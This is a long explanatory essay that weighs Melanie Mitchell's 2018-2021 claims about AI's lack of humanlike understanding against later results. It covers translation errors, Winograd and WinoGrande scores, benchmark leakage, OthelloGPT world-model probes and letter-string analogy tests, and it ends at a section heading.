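# How Melanie Mitchell's assessments of AI capabilities have fared over time

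## What Mitchell claimed from 2018 to 2021, and how the claims can be judged

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a prominent sceptic about claims that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon match human intelligence. Between 2018 and 2021 she argued that AI systems lacked humanlike understanding and common sense, that small changes in a problem could make them fail, and that their scores on standard tests overstated their abilities. AI has changed greatly since then, so one can now compare her claims with what later systems did. The comparison needs care because her claims differ in kind, and a new result can bear on one but not another.

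Mitchell taught high-school mathematics before going into AI. According to a 2021 profile and interview in Quanta Magazine, *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she read Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, sought him out and persuaded him to give her an internship. She built Copycat under him, a program that solves letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", and received her PhD in 1990. Much of her later criticism stems from this work. She holds that people make sense of a new situation by mapping it onto one they already know, and she looks for that ability in machines.

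### The texts, and the systems of the time

The earliest text is *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, an essay that Mitchell published in the New York Times on 5 November 2018 and that the journal *Information* reprinted in 2019. It is about deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, in which a neural network learns a task from a very large number of examples. The network is a program with layers of simple units, and it learns as an algorithm adjusts the connections between them. By 2018 such networks could recognise faces, transcribe speech, translate between many languages and beat the best human players at chess and Go. Mitchell acknowledged these successes but also listed odd failures. For instance, when researchers inserted a small elephant into a picture of a living room, vision programs began to misclassify the other objects in it.

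Her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* followed in 2019. That year she told the physicist Sean Carroll, in the podcast episode *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, that the idea came from a meeting at Google. Hofstadter had told the engineers there that AI terrified him, because shallow tricks might be enough to reproduce what he found most profound in the human mind. The engineers thought human-level AI was getting much closer. Mitchell shared neither his terror nor their optimism, and set out to learn the actual state of the field.

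In August 2020 she turned to language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. Large ones can answer questions and write fluent prose, and today's chatbots are built on them. OpenAI gave her access to GPT-3, one of the largest of the time, which had learned from the text of thousands of websites and books. She tried it on her old letter puzzles, with mixed results, and described the test in *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* In 2021 she wrote *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, a paper on why experts keep expecting too much too soon, and in December of that year an essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* All three pieces came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

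### Her terms

Mitchell calls a system brittle when it makes unpredictable errors in situations that differ from its training data, even where the difference would not trouble a person. In 2021 she attributed this to shortcuts, which are statistical associations in the data that lead a machine to the right answer for the wrong reason. Her example in Quanta Magazine is the sentence "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster." A language model can correctly identify "it" as the sports car because sports cars and speed appear together so often in English text, without understanding what it takes for one vehicle to pass another. Shortcuts matter a great deal on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items that researchers use to score and compare systems. If a pattern in the items reveals the answers, a machine can earn a high score for reading comprehension without comprehending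 much.

Humanlike understanding is harder to define. Mitchell uses the term roughly to mean grasping a situation as people do, through concepts, analogies to earlier experience and common sense. Common sense here is everyday knowledge of objects, space, time, causes and other people's aims, together with the ability to apply it in new situations. In October 2018 she and two colleagues held a workshop on understanding in Santa Fe, with thirty participants from AI, psychology, philosophy and other fields. She conceded in her report on the workshop, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020), that "understanding" and "meaning" are ill-defined. The participants offered no definition, but they listed things that go with understanding in people and animals, including causal models of the world, the ability to model one's own thinking and, more controversially, having a body.

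One participant suggested testing whether a machine has the concept of jumping by asking it to jump on command, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, and jump without hitting the ceiling. A machine could pass or fail that test, but the list as a whole is harder to judge because the participants did not specify how many of its items a system needs. A critic who thinks a body is essential could also reject any result from a system that only handles text.

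### Four kinds of claim

Some of her claims describe systems that existed at the time. She told Carroll about a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout at a superhuman level but could not play at all once another group moved the paddle up by two pixels. A claim like this is true or false of a particular program at a particular date. A critic would have to rerun the program and find no failure, or show that the case was unusual. A later program that can play with the moved paddle doesn't affect whether the claim was true.

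Mitchell also made claims about the limits of particular methods. In the strongest, from the December 2021 essay for Quanta Magazine, she argued that language requires understanding of the world and that "a machine exposed only to language cannot gain such an understanding". One counterexample would refute this, but failures can only support it, since a larger system might succeed. People will dispute any counterexample. Many leading chatbots now learn from images and from practice at solving problems, as well as from text, so a defender can reply that the method has changed. "Understanding" is also loose enough that a defender can deny the system has it. Mitchell stated other limits more cautiously. In July 2021 she told Quanta that some people would argue that systems like GPT-3 will learn to abstract if they get enough data, but added, "I don't think so."

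Mitchell's writing contains few forecasts with dates, and she took those dates from people she disagreed with. In 2018 she quoted a prediction by Shane Legg of Google DeepMind that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, and wrote that she was "certain" such forecasts would fall short. Disputes like this can be settled once the date has passed, provided that both sides agree on what human level means.

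Mitchell also made claims about what test scores show. By 2021 machines had outscored people on several well-known benchmarks, including the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Mitchell replied that these tests cover only very limited versions of the abilities they are named for, and that many of them permit shortcuts. She later said much the same about the pronoun puzzles known as Winograd schemas. A still higher score on the same benchmark doesn't answer her objection, because she had already granted the high scores. Researchers can check her claim better by removing the giveaway patterns, rewording the questions or writing new ones. If the machine's score then drops sharply and people's scores do not, she was right about that benchmark. If the machine's score holds up through many such changes, her objection loses its force.

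Mitchell's claims from this period can't be combined into a numerical score. The Brier score is a standard measure for forecasters who attach probabilities to dated events. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. Most of Mitchell's claims have no date, threshold or probability. One could read "certain" as a *p* of 1, but that yields only one or two data points, and even then the value of *o* depends on how human-level AI is defined.

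### The bear-headed man and the pig in the pen

Two errors described in the 2018 essay show why it can be important to distinguish a claim from its explanation. The speech-recognition program on Mitchell's phone transcribed "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as "The bear headed man needed a hat". Google Translate turned "I put the pig in the pen" into "Je mets le cochon dans le stylo", using the French word for a writing pen.

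As descriptions, these claims are unremarkable, since anyone with the same programs could have tried the sentences that week. Mitchell also credited the technology's successes, telling Carroll a year later that speech recognition had been an "amazingly successful" product of deep learning.

Mitchell's explanation, a separate claim, was that the programs did not understand their inputs in any humanlike way, which made them "susceptible to unexpected errors". "Bareheaded" and "bear headed", for example, sound the same, so to choose between them a listener has to know that a man with nothing on his head is the one who needs a hat. A reader works out which kind of pen the sentence is about from the size of pigs and where farmers keep them.

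Suppose a later version of Google Translate correctly translates the pig's "pen" as an enclosure. The program may have gained the kind of knowledge Mitchell had in mind. It may instead have used a shortcut, favouring the right French word because "pig" and "pen" appeared together in enough farming texts. Or its developers may have read the New York Times and corrected that one sentence. The translation alone would not show which explanation was right. The correction would refute a prediction that the error would persist, but Mitchell made no such prediction about these sentences. Her closest remark was that deeper networks and larger datasets alone were "not likely" to unlock the barrier of meaning.

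Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who organised the first conference on machine translation, made a definite claim in 1960. He described a boy who finds his toy box, with the sentence "The box was in the pen", and asserted that "no existing or imaginable program" could determine that this pen is a playpen. Farrell (2024), a translator, recounts the example in *You, human* and had the passage translated into Italian. GPT-4 chose *penna*, the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL chose *recinto*, an enclosure for animals, which is big enough to hold a box.

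Farrell denied that the two programs had acquired any sense of size. He illustrated this with a puzzle he had given his readers, containing sentences in two unknown languages, which most of them could translate by matching up blocks of words. The languages were English and Italian in code, and the readers had correctly translated "The red book is on the table" without knowing it was about a book.

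So a right answer does not prove understanding, but on Mitchell's own terms it is still evidence of it. In 2021 Mitchell thought it "seems clear" from neural networks' non-humanlike errors and vulnerability to doctored inputs that they do not understand their data in the human sense. That inference assumes that a system without understanding is more likely to make such errors than a system with it, and therefore less likely to avoid them. Each sentence that a new system gets right therefore raises the odds that it understands, if only slightly. The increase is smaller when a shortcut could easily have produced the same answer, and a shortcut would work very well for the sentence about a pig in a pen.

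Rewording makes shortcuts harder to use. Since 2016, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has collected simple sentences that translation programs get wrong, and he often tries small variations. French has one verb for a person who works and another for a machine that works. *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023) reports that in March 2023 Google Translate correctly translated "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working" but got it wrong when there were several mechanics. When the mechanics had come to fix "the clock and the dishwasher", only Bing Chat, which Davis presumed to run on GPT-4, chose the right verb. Bing Chat understood "people like Biden" as a statement about Biden's popularity in one sentence but misread "people like the Bidens" in the next.

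Corrected errors could also come back. In *Google Translate fails on simple sentences* (2022), Davis noted that Google Translate had translated a pregnant dog as feminine in French in July 2021, but as masculine again by the following April. He chose his sentences because programs failed on them, and he warned against treating the list as a benchmark. He also found that the programs had improved steadily.

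Since then, developers have switched to large language models for translation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the 2025 entries to the general task at the field's annual evaluation were based on these models, and MultiLingual's *Beyond the Marketing* reports that Google says its translation system runs on Gemini 3 Pro. The University of Edinburgh describes Google's translations between languages such as English and Spanish as often flawless, with occasional failures on idioms, place names and technical terms.

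The best current evidence on the "pen" problem comes from tests of word sense disambiguation, in which a system picks a word's meaning in context from a list. For years the best specialised programs scored between about 79 and 83 per cent on the standard English test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on a version with corrected answers, where the leading models scored near 95 per cent and the best scored 95.6. These figures are an upper limit on how well the models would do without a list of meanings to choose from. On hard items with very fine distinctions of meaning, a top model still did worse than professional lexicographers, who often disagreed among themselves, but with coarser distinctions it fell within their range. The difference between a pen that is an enclosure and a pen that is a writing instrument is about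 as coarse as any in English, so a leading model of 2026 should seldom confuse them.

Words that sound alike still cause errors in speech recognition, at least in Japanese and Chinese, which have many of them. In *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026), researchers first trained a speech recogniser's language model to turn written sounds into words. This cut errors in the two languages by 27 to 72 per cent, but many of the remaining mistakes still confused words that sound alike, as in "bear-headed" for "bareheaded". One system replaced the Japanese word *kaiki*, meaning "regression", with another word pronounced *kaiki*, meaning "recovery from illness". That system had learned from only ten hours of speech, far less than a commercial product would.

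A harder test is a sentence in which the more likely word is wrong. *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tests Qwen3-ASR, a current speech recogniser, on a collection of Mandarin puns of this kind. An English equivalent would be a story about a man with the head of a bear. A program that had only learned to associate "bareheaded" with "hat" would transcribe Mitchell's sentence correctly but get the story wrong, while a listener who understood what was being said would get both right.

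## Language understanding and common sense

Winograd schemas are a similar test that uses pronouns. In her 2021 essay for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell gave the example "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full." Here "it" refers to the cup, but replacing "full" with "empty" makes it refer to the bottle. Because the two sentences have the same grammar, a reader seems to need to know what pouring does to each container.

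In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test of machine understanding. He named them after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained the first one. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), the examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A crude rule, such as always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so it scores about 50 per cent.

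### The scores

At first machines did little better than chance on Winograd schemas. The winner of a 2016 competition got 58 per cent right. In 2020 OpenAI reported nearly 90 per cent for GPT-3, and by the time Mitchell wrote her essay the best language models had reached about 97 per cent on the schemas in SuperGLUE, a well-known collection of language tests, which is about the same as people score. If anything, her figures understate the improvement. The 2016 competition used sixty pronoun problems from books, newspapers and magazines rather than true schemas, and Kocijan and colleagues report that the winning program scored only 52.8 per cent on the standard set of 273 schemas.

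In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tried to make the test harder to cheat. They paid online workers to write WinoGrande, a much larger set of 44,000 sentences. In one item, the test-taker must decide whether a door or a window had less grease on its hinges, given that the door opened louder than the window. The researchers then discarded items that a simple program could solve. *WinoWhat* (2025) gives the best machine score in the original WinoGrande paper as 79.1 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people.

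Within two years the best programs scored close to 90 per cent. Mitchell called this a "surprise" and credited it almost entirely to larger networks and more training data. She still thought it unlikely that the programs had humanlike common sense.

Scores have since risen further. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the English items and a careful Estonian translation.

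| Year | System | Preparation for the test | WinoGrande score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa | trained on WinoGrande items | 79.1% | *WinoWhat* |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | a few examples at most | 77.7% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| 2021 | Unicorn | trained on WinoGrande and similar tests | 91.2% | Kocijan and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | a few examples | 87.5% | *WinoWhat* |
| 2025 | GPT-5, without extended reasoning | three examples | 83.5% | Ojastu and colleagues |
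| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | three examples | 89.6% | Ojastu and colleagues |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | three examples | 94.7% | Ojastu and colleagues |

The programs Mitchell discussed in 2021 had practised on thousands of WinoGrande items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people after seeing three.

### Her reasons for doubt

Mitchell objected mainly that a system could find the answers from word associations, as in her example of the sports car and the mail truck. Levesque had foreseen this, and his rules excluded a nearly identical pair about a racecar zooming past a school bus because "racecar" and "fast" so often appear together. Even so, human checkers identified 37 of the 273 schemas, or 13.6 per cent, as solvable by association. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired or removed, and "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees.

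These giveaways are too few to explain the high scores. A program that solved all 37 by association and guessed at the rest would average about 57 per cent. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Back to Square One* with a version of RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande. It scored 89.7 per cent on the full set and 89.5 per cent without the 37 items.

They also looked for cues too subtle for people to notice. They deleted both nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and still asked the model which noun was meant. A person could only guess, and guessing gets both sentences of a pair right 25 per cent of the time. The model got both right 40 per cent of the time on the original schemas and 31 per cent on WinoGrande, so both sets contained hidden cues, though WinoGrande had fewer. With the nouns in place, the model got 79 per cent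 of the original pairs right, so these cues explain only part of its success.

Mitchell also suspected that the filtering of WinoGrande had been too weak, and later work supports her. Kocijan and colleagues found items that a program could still solve by association. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the program must decide which of them had terrible nerves. Other items contained their own answer or were hard to follow. But flawed items can also lower a score. Ojastu and colleagues judged 89 of the 1,767 test items to be ambiguous or wrongly marked. Four open models averaged 56.5 per cent on these items in English, close to chance, and 73 per cent on the corrected Estonian versions.

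Her last reason was that models did much worse when they had to get both twins right. She was referring to a result like that of Elazar and colleagues, whose model scored 71.5 per cent on single WinoGrande sentences that had a twin but only 58.5 per cent on pairs. Some of that fall comes from scoring by pairs. If a test consists entirely of pairs and someone gets a share *p* of the single sentences right, the share of pairs with both right is between 2*p* − 1 and *p*, because each mistake spoils at most one pair. People, at 94 per cent on single sentences, would get at least 88 per cent of pairs, so the model was far behind them, as Mitchell wrote.

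But the model behind this result scored only 78 per cent on the full set, and Mitchell used the result to discount programs that scored 90. By the same arithmetic, a system that scores 94.7 per cent would get both items right in at least 89.4 per cent of pairs, which leaves little room for a gap between it and people. It would still be worth testing current models on pairs directly, because more than half of the filtered WinoGrande items have no twin, and RoBERTa did worse on the items that have one.

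Elazar and colleagues concluded that models learned common sense from thousands of practice items rather than from their general training. Without that practice, none of the six models they tried beat chance on WinoGrande pairs. Their conclusion was reasonable in 2021, but it doesn't fit a model that needs only three examples.

Memorised answers are another possible explanation, but the Estonian results count against it. The translators changed names and sometimes details, such as replacing a desert cactus with an island juniper, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.7 per cent. Five commercial models averaged 87.8 per cent in Estonian and 88.2 per cent in English. The models could not have recalled the Estonian sentences word for word, but this evidence is not decisive because a model could carry a remembered answer from one language to another.

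Mitchell's objections have become much weaker on these tests. But Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who developed the challenge with Levesque, share her doubt that the tests measure common sense. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which they co-wrote, they conclude that they were wrong to assume a machine would need common sense to work out pronouns just because people use it. Someone who knows that large objects don't fit into small containers can use that fact to pack a suitcase, follow a film or direct a robot, but working out a pronoun correctly shows only that a program can apply the fact to pronouns. Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that contestants would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence.

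Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it. Mitchell has since acknowledged that chatbots can do something similar. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she wrote that they produce accurate and incisive summaries of books, but summarise nonexistent books with the same confidence.

### Test names and leaked questions

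In her 2021 paper on why AI is hard, Mitchell argued that the names of benchmarks encourage people to read too much into them. She borrowed the term "wishful mnemonic" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested that they use the name "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince themselves that it understood anything. Mitchell applied the term to the names of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) and the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). In SQuAD, a system only has to find the stretch of a given text that answers a question. When machines overtook people on tests like these, one headline announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

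The language model BERT came close to human performance on a test of argument comprehension. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they rewrote the items to remove this pattern, BERT's score fell to roughly chance, which suggests the original test measured something very different from argument comprehension. This supports Mitchell's point about that benchmark, but the results on the 273 schemas make clear that the same cause can't be assumed for every high score.

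In 2026 she put more weight on a different problem, often called data contamination, in which test questions can end up in a model's training data. Her example in The Yale Review was GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes several ways this happens. Some tests take their questions from the web, online quizzes reuse test questions, and blogs and papers quote them as examples. The problem also applied to the scores Mitchell cited in 2021, since GPT-3's training text contained some of the Winograd schemas.

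*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures how far test questions have leaked into four base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to be chatbots. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question and checked whether it produced other test questions and their answers that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a test of knowledge and common sense. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. That penalty is harsh, since the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them.

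The other models' averages fell much less, DeepSeek's by only 1.5 points. None of the four models reproduced any items from HellaSwag or PIQA, two other tests of common sense. All four reproduced 13 to 14 per cent of WinoGrande, but this may not be evidence of a leak, because the test's sentences come in near-identical pairs and a model that has just read one can easily write the other. Mitchell is right that leaks can make a score worthless, but whether they have done so has to be checked for each model and test.

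### A machine exposed only to language

Mitchell's boldest claim was that a machine cannot learn to understand the world from language alone, because, she argued, text leaves out what everybody knows. For example, writers rarely explain that vehicles are objects or that drivers have plans. She thought machines would first need the basic knowledge of space, time and objects that infants may be born with, which she called "infant metaphysics".

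Read as a claim about behaviour, this means that a system that learns only from text will never handle language as well as someone who knows the world. Much of the evidence now goes against it. GPT-3 learned from text and did well on Winograd schemas, even allowing for test questions that leaked into its training data. Following a story also requires keeping track of where things are and what has happened to them. In 2023 researchers tested this with descriptions of objects in boxes. Text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) failed completely, and GPT-3.5, which had also learned from computer code, was the first to succeed. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters do this better than people in natural stories.

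Language models seem to learn less about the senses and movement from text than they do about other subjects. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compares people's knowledge of concepts with that of language models. Models trained on language alone closely matched people on emotion, for instance, but their knowledge of sensory and motor features was poor. Mitchell's claim holds up better for physical sensations, such as how sandpaper feels, than for things like the plot of a novel.

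The claim can also be about what happens inside the machine. A model might give the right answers without containing anything that corresponds to cars, cups or people. Researchers usually discuss this in terms of world models, which are internal representations of how some part of the world works. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), Mitchell followed Jacob Andreas of MIT in describing a range of them, with the solar system as an example. The weakest is a table of memorised answers. A map shows where the planets are, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, shows how their positions change. A simulator can also be used to explore hypotheticals, such as how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell knew of little evidence that language models had anything like a detailed simulator.

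The best-known evidence for world models comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, OthelloGPT, on 20 million sequences of legal moves. The sequences contained only symbols such as "E3" and "D3", with no information about a board or players, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. To find out whether it represented the board, the researchers trained separate programs, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. Simple probes failed, but more powerful ones were about 98 per cent accurate. Mitchell was unimpressed, because a powerful probe might compute the state of the board itself rather than read it from the network.

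Then Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, and colleagues tried simple probes again, using the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player who had just moved, instead of "black" and "white". Accuracy rose to 99.5 per cent. When they altered the network's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match. Mitchell (2025) recounts in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this made her rethink her position. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

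Othello is far simpler than the world, and OthelloGPT wasn't trained on human language. But the result still weakens the argument that a machine can't learn what its text leaves out, because the network learned about the board from training data that didn't mention one.

It is less clear what kind of representation the network has. In 2024, students on a programme run by Nanda found many small rules in it, each covering a few squares. One unit responded if A4 had just been played while B4 and C4 were occupied, and then updated three squares. Some of the rules contradicted each other, but together they almost always gave the right board. Mitchell concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models.

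Results from other areas are mixed. Networks trained on routes through a city predicted them almost perfectly, but their internal maps made no spatial sense. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) introduces a test that repeatedly gives a trained network small new datasets and checks which patterns it tends to fit to them. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics from planetary orbits should favour patterns that obey it, but the networks tested did not. Language models can also answer questions about the boxes correctly in an unexpected way. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) shows models gathering the relevant words when asked about a box, instead of updating a picture of all the boxes as they read.

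The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts a model as having a world model if researchers can recover a relevant property of the world from its internal activity and that activity affects its predictions. OthelloGPT meets this definition, but Mitchell also wants the representation to be abstract and easy to use, which nobody has shown for OthelloGPT.

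Most leading chatbots fall outside the claim as she worded it, since they also learn from images. It is less clear whether human feedback puts a model outside the claim. Workers choose the best of several responses, and their choices carry judgements about what is true or sensible, but they are still judging text. Tool use is a stronger case, because a model that runs a program and reads the error message has acted and met with a consequence, even if the message is only words. Mitchell wrote in 2026 that chatbots are "not simply language models". Their performance therefore can't refute or support her 2021 claim.

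These additions have not made the machines' concepts fully humanlike either. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two psychology experiments in which people list the properties of a concept and repeated them with 21 models, including leading ones. The models consistently differed from people in how they tied abstract concepts to experience, although one family of models contained internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life.

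Mitchell still holds that language alone won't be enough, because people have bodies, explore the world and care what happens to them. But her position has softened. She now accepts that language captures "an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds". She also says that any world models AI systems have are "not like ours", which is a weaker claim than saying they can't have any.

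### Different modes of understanding

The idea that machines might understand in their own way goes back to *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), which Mitchell wrote with her Santa Fe Institute colleague David Krakauer and which appeared in a journal in 2023. The paper cites a survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense; 51% said yes and 49% said no.

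They asked whether it is simply a mistake to speak of understanding in such systems, and whether the systems form concepts like those people use. If they don't, the next questions were whether correlations on an enormous scale might serve the same purpose, and whether it would then still make sense to call the correlations "spurious" or the solutions "shortcuts". They described human understanding as needing little data and producing compact causal explanations, such as Newton's explanation of the planets' motion. A language model needs vast amounts of data and may predict better than any person without such an explanation. They suggested calling this a new mode of understanding.

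This undercuts how Mitchell argued in 2021, when she treated evidence that a model could have used correlations as a reason to deny that it understood. Such evidence might now show only that the model understands differently. But the new view makes her denial of humanlike understanding harder to refute. Mitchell and Krakauer thought it possible that any test will contain correlations too complex for people to notice, which would let a large model score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. If so, no test score could prove her wrong, and researchers would have to look at how a model reaches its answers.

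The two modes should still differ in practice when the situation changes. A person who has learned Othello can play on a ten-by-ten board after a moment's thought. Mitchell argued that the many small rules in OthelloGPT are specific to the eight-by-eight board and would not easily carry over to another.

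## Analogy, abstraction and brittleness

Mitchell calls this kind of transfer analogy, and she was testing programs for it decades before OthelloGPT. Copycat, the program she wrote for her PhD, worked on letter-string puzzles. In a typical puzzle, abcd changes to abce, and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm, because they notice that the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet and do the same with the l. The rule "replace the last letter with e" also fits and gives ijke, but few people choose that answer.

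Hofstadter invented these puzzles in the early 1980s as miniature situations that require almost no outside knowledge. Copycat solved many of them, and its preferred answers largely matched those of the people Mitchell surveyed, although people could do much more. For instance, Copycat lacked the concept of an alphabet that starts again after z, so it never turned xyz into xya.

### GPT-3 and Copycat's puzzles

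When Mitchell first tried such puzzles on GPT-3 in August 2020, it "performed abysmally". She posted the results on Twitter, where several people told her to put spaces between the letters. GPT-3 processes text in chunks that often contain several letters, so without spaces it may not have distinguished individual letters. With spaces it began to answer correctly, and she joked that "Copycat is toast." Some readers took her results as a sign of humanlike thinking, so she ran a more careful test, giving GPT-3 each prompt five times.

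GPT-3 could not solve the puzzles without first seeing a solved example. After one example, it was right every time on a new string of the same length, but it needed three examples of different lengths before it could handle a longer string. It correctly extended sststu to sststuv, which seems to require dividing the string into s, st and stu. But it never treated jyyqqq as one j, two ys and three qs, which would have led it to jyyqqqq.

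Mitchell thought GPT-3's need for examples defeated the purpose, since people don't practise analogies before making them. She wrote that robust humanlike performance would take "something quite different" from a statistical language model like GPT-3. She called this an intuition, and her trouble with the spaces had just shown how easily a question's format can hide an ability.

### Reordered alphabets

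Her finding about examples soon went out of date. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested a later version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. Without any solved examples, it scored higher on letter-string puzzles than the average of 57 university students, and it tended to do worse on the same types of puzzle as they did. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies.

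Familiarity could still explain the score, because the alphabet appears in its normal order many times on the web. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) therefore tested people and models on made-up alphabets in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One alphabet swaps b and u, so it begins with aucde and, near the end, runs qrstbv. If aucd changes to auce in this alphabet, then qrst should change to qrsb, because b now follows t. A solver that relies on the usual order would answer qrsu. Other alphabets reordered up to twenty letters or used symbols instead.

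On the simplest puzzles, the 263 people in the study scored 75 per cent across all the alphabets, and they did about as well with unfamiliar alphabets as with the normal one. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored between 35 and 49 per cent and got much worse as the alphabet became less familiar. On the hardest puzzles, which might reverse a string and also insert irrelevant letters, people scored 26 per cent and GPT-4 about 20, so the human advantage was large only on the easy puzzles.

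Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one entry missing. The models did better than people when the missing entry was in the bottom right corner. When it was elsewhere, the models' scores dropped sharply, while people's did not drop. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly changed either group's scores.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the reordered alphabets tested counting more than analogy. One of their alphabets begins with xylkwbfzt and later contains qahvgm. If qahv changes to qahm, the solver has to see that m comes two places after v, then count two places on from f to turn kwbf into kwbt. Language models of the time were bad at counting along a list. When GPT-4 could write and run computer code,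 it used the code to look up each letter's position and did about as well as people. In the published version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 solved only 22 per cent of the puzzles without code, and that it could correctly say how far apart two letters were 11 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just copying similar puzzles from its training data. Nobody had told it to use code, and it did equally well with a second new alphabet. But poor counting doesn't obviously explain why moving the gap in a digit matrix caused so much trouble, since the move gives the solver nothing extra to count.

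Mitchell later co-wrote a study that tested the counting explanation more directly, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026). It gave short puzzles to adults, to children aged seven to nine, and to Claude 3.5, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek one, then in an invented list of symbols. Claude 3.5 could name the letters before and after a given letter about equally well in all three, but its puzzle score fell from 68 per cent in the Latin alphabet to 46 per cent with symbols.

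| Puzzle | Change | People, before and after | Model, before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | gap moved | 72%, 77% | GPT-4: 81%, 48% | Lewis and Mitchell |
| Digit matrices | symbols for digits | 72%, 70% | GPT-4: 81%, 79% | Lewis and Mitchell |
| Letter strings | Greek alphabet | adults 88%, 91%; children 62%, 66% | GPT-4o: 85%, 63% | Stevenson and colleagues |
| Letter strings | list of symbols | adults 88%, 89%; children 62%, 67% | GPT-4o: 85%, 48% | Stevenson and colleagues |

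The models in these two studies had to answer almost immediately. Stevenson and colleagues cut off each answer after ten tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room to write out any reasoning. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might do much better. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left them for later research.

Reasoning models have also had trouble with related puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, a well-known IQ test. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6 per cent on the standard problems to 17.0 per cent on a new set, and DeepSeek R1 from 80.6 to 23.2. However, the new problems were longer, used a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the solver was seeing. Mitchell's charge of brittleness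 concerns changes that would not trouble a person, but people might also find these new problems harder.

### ARC and ConceptARC

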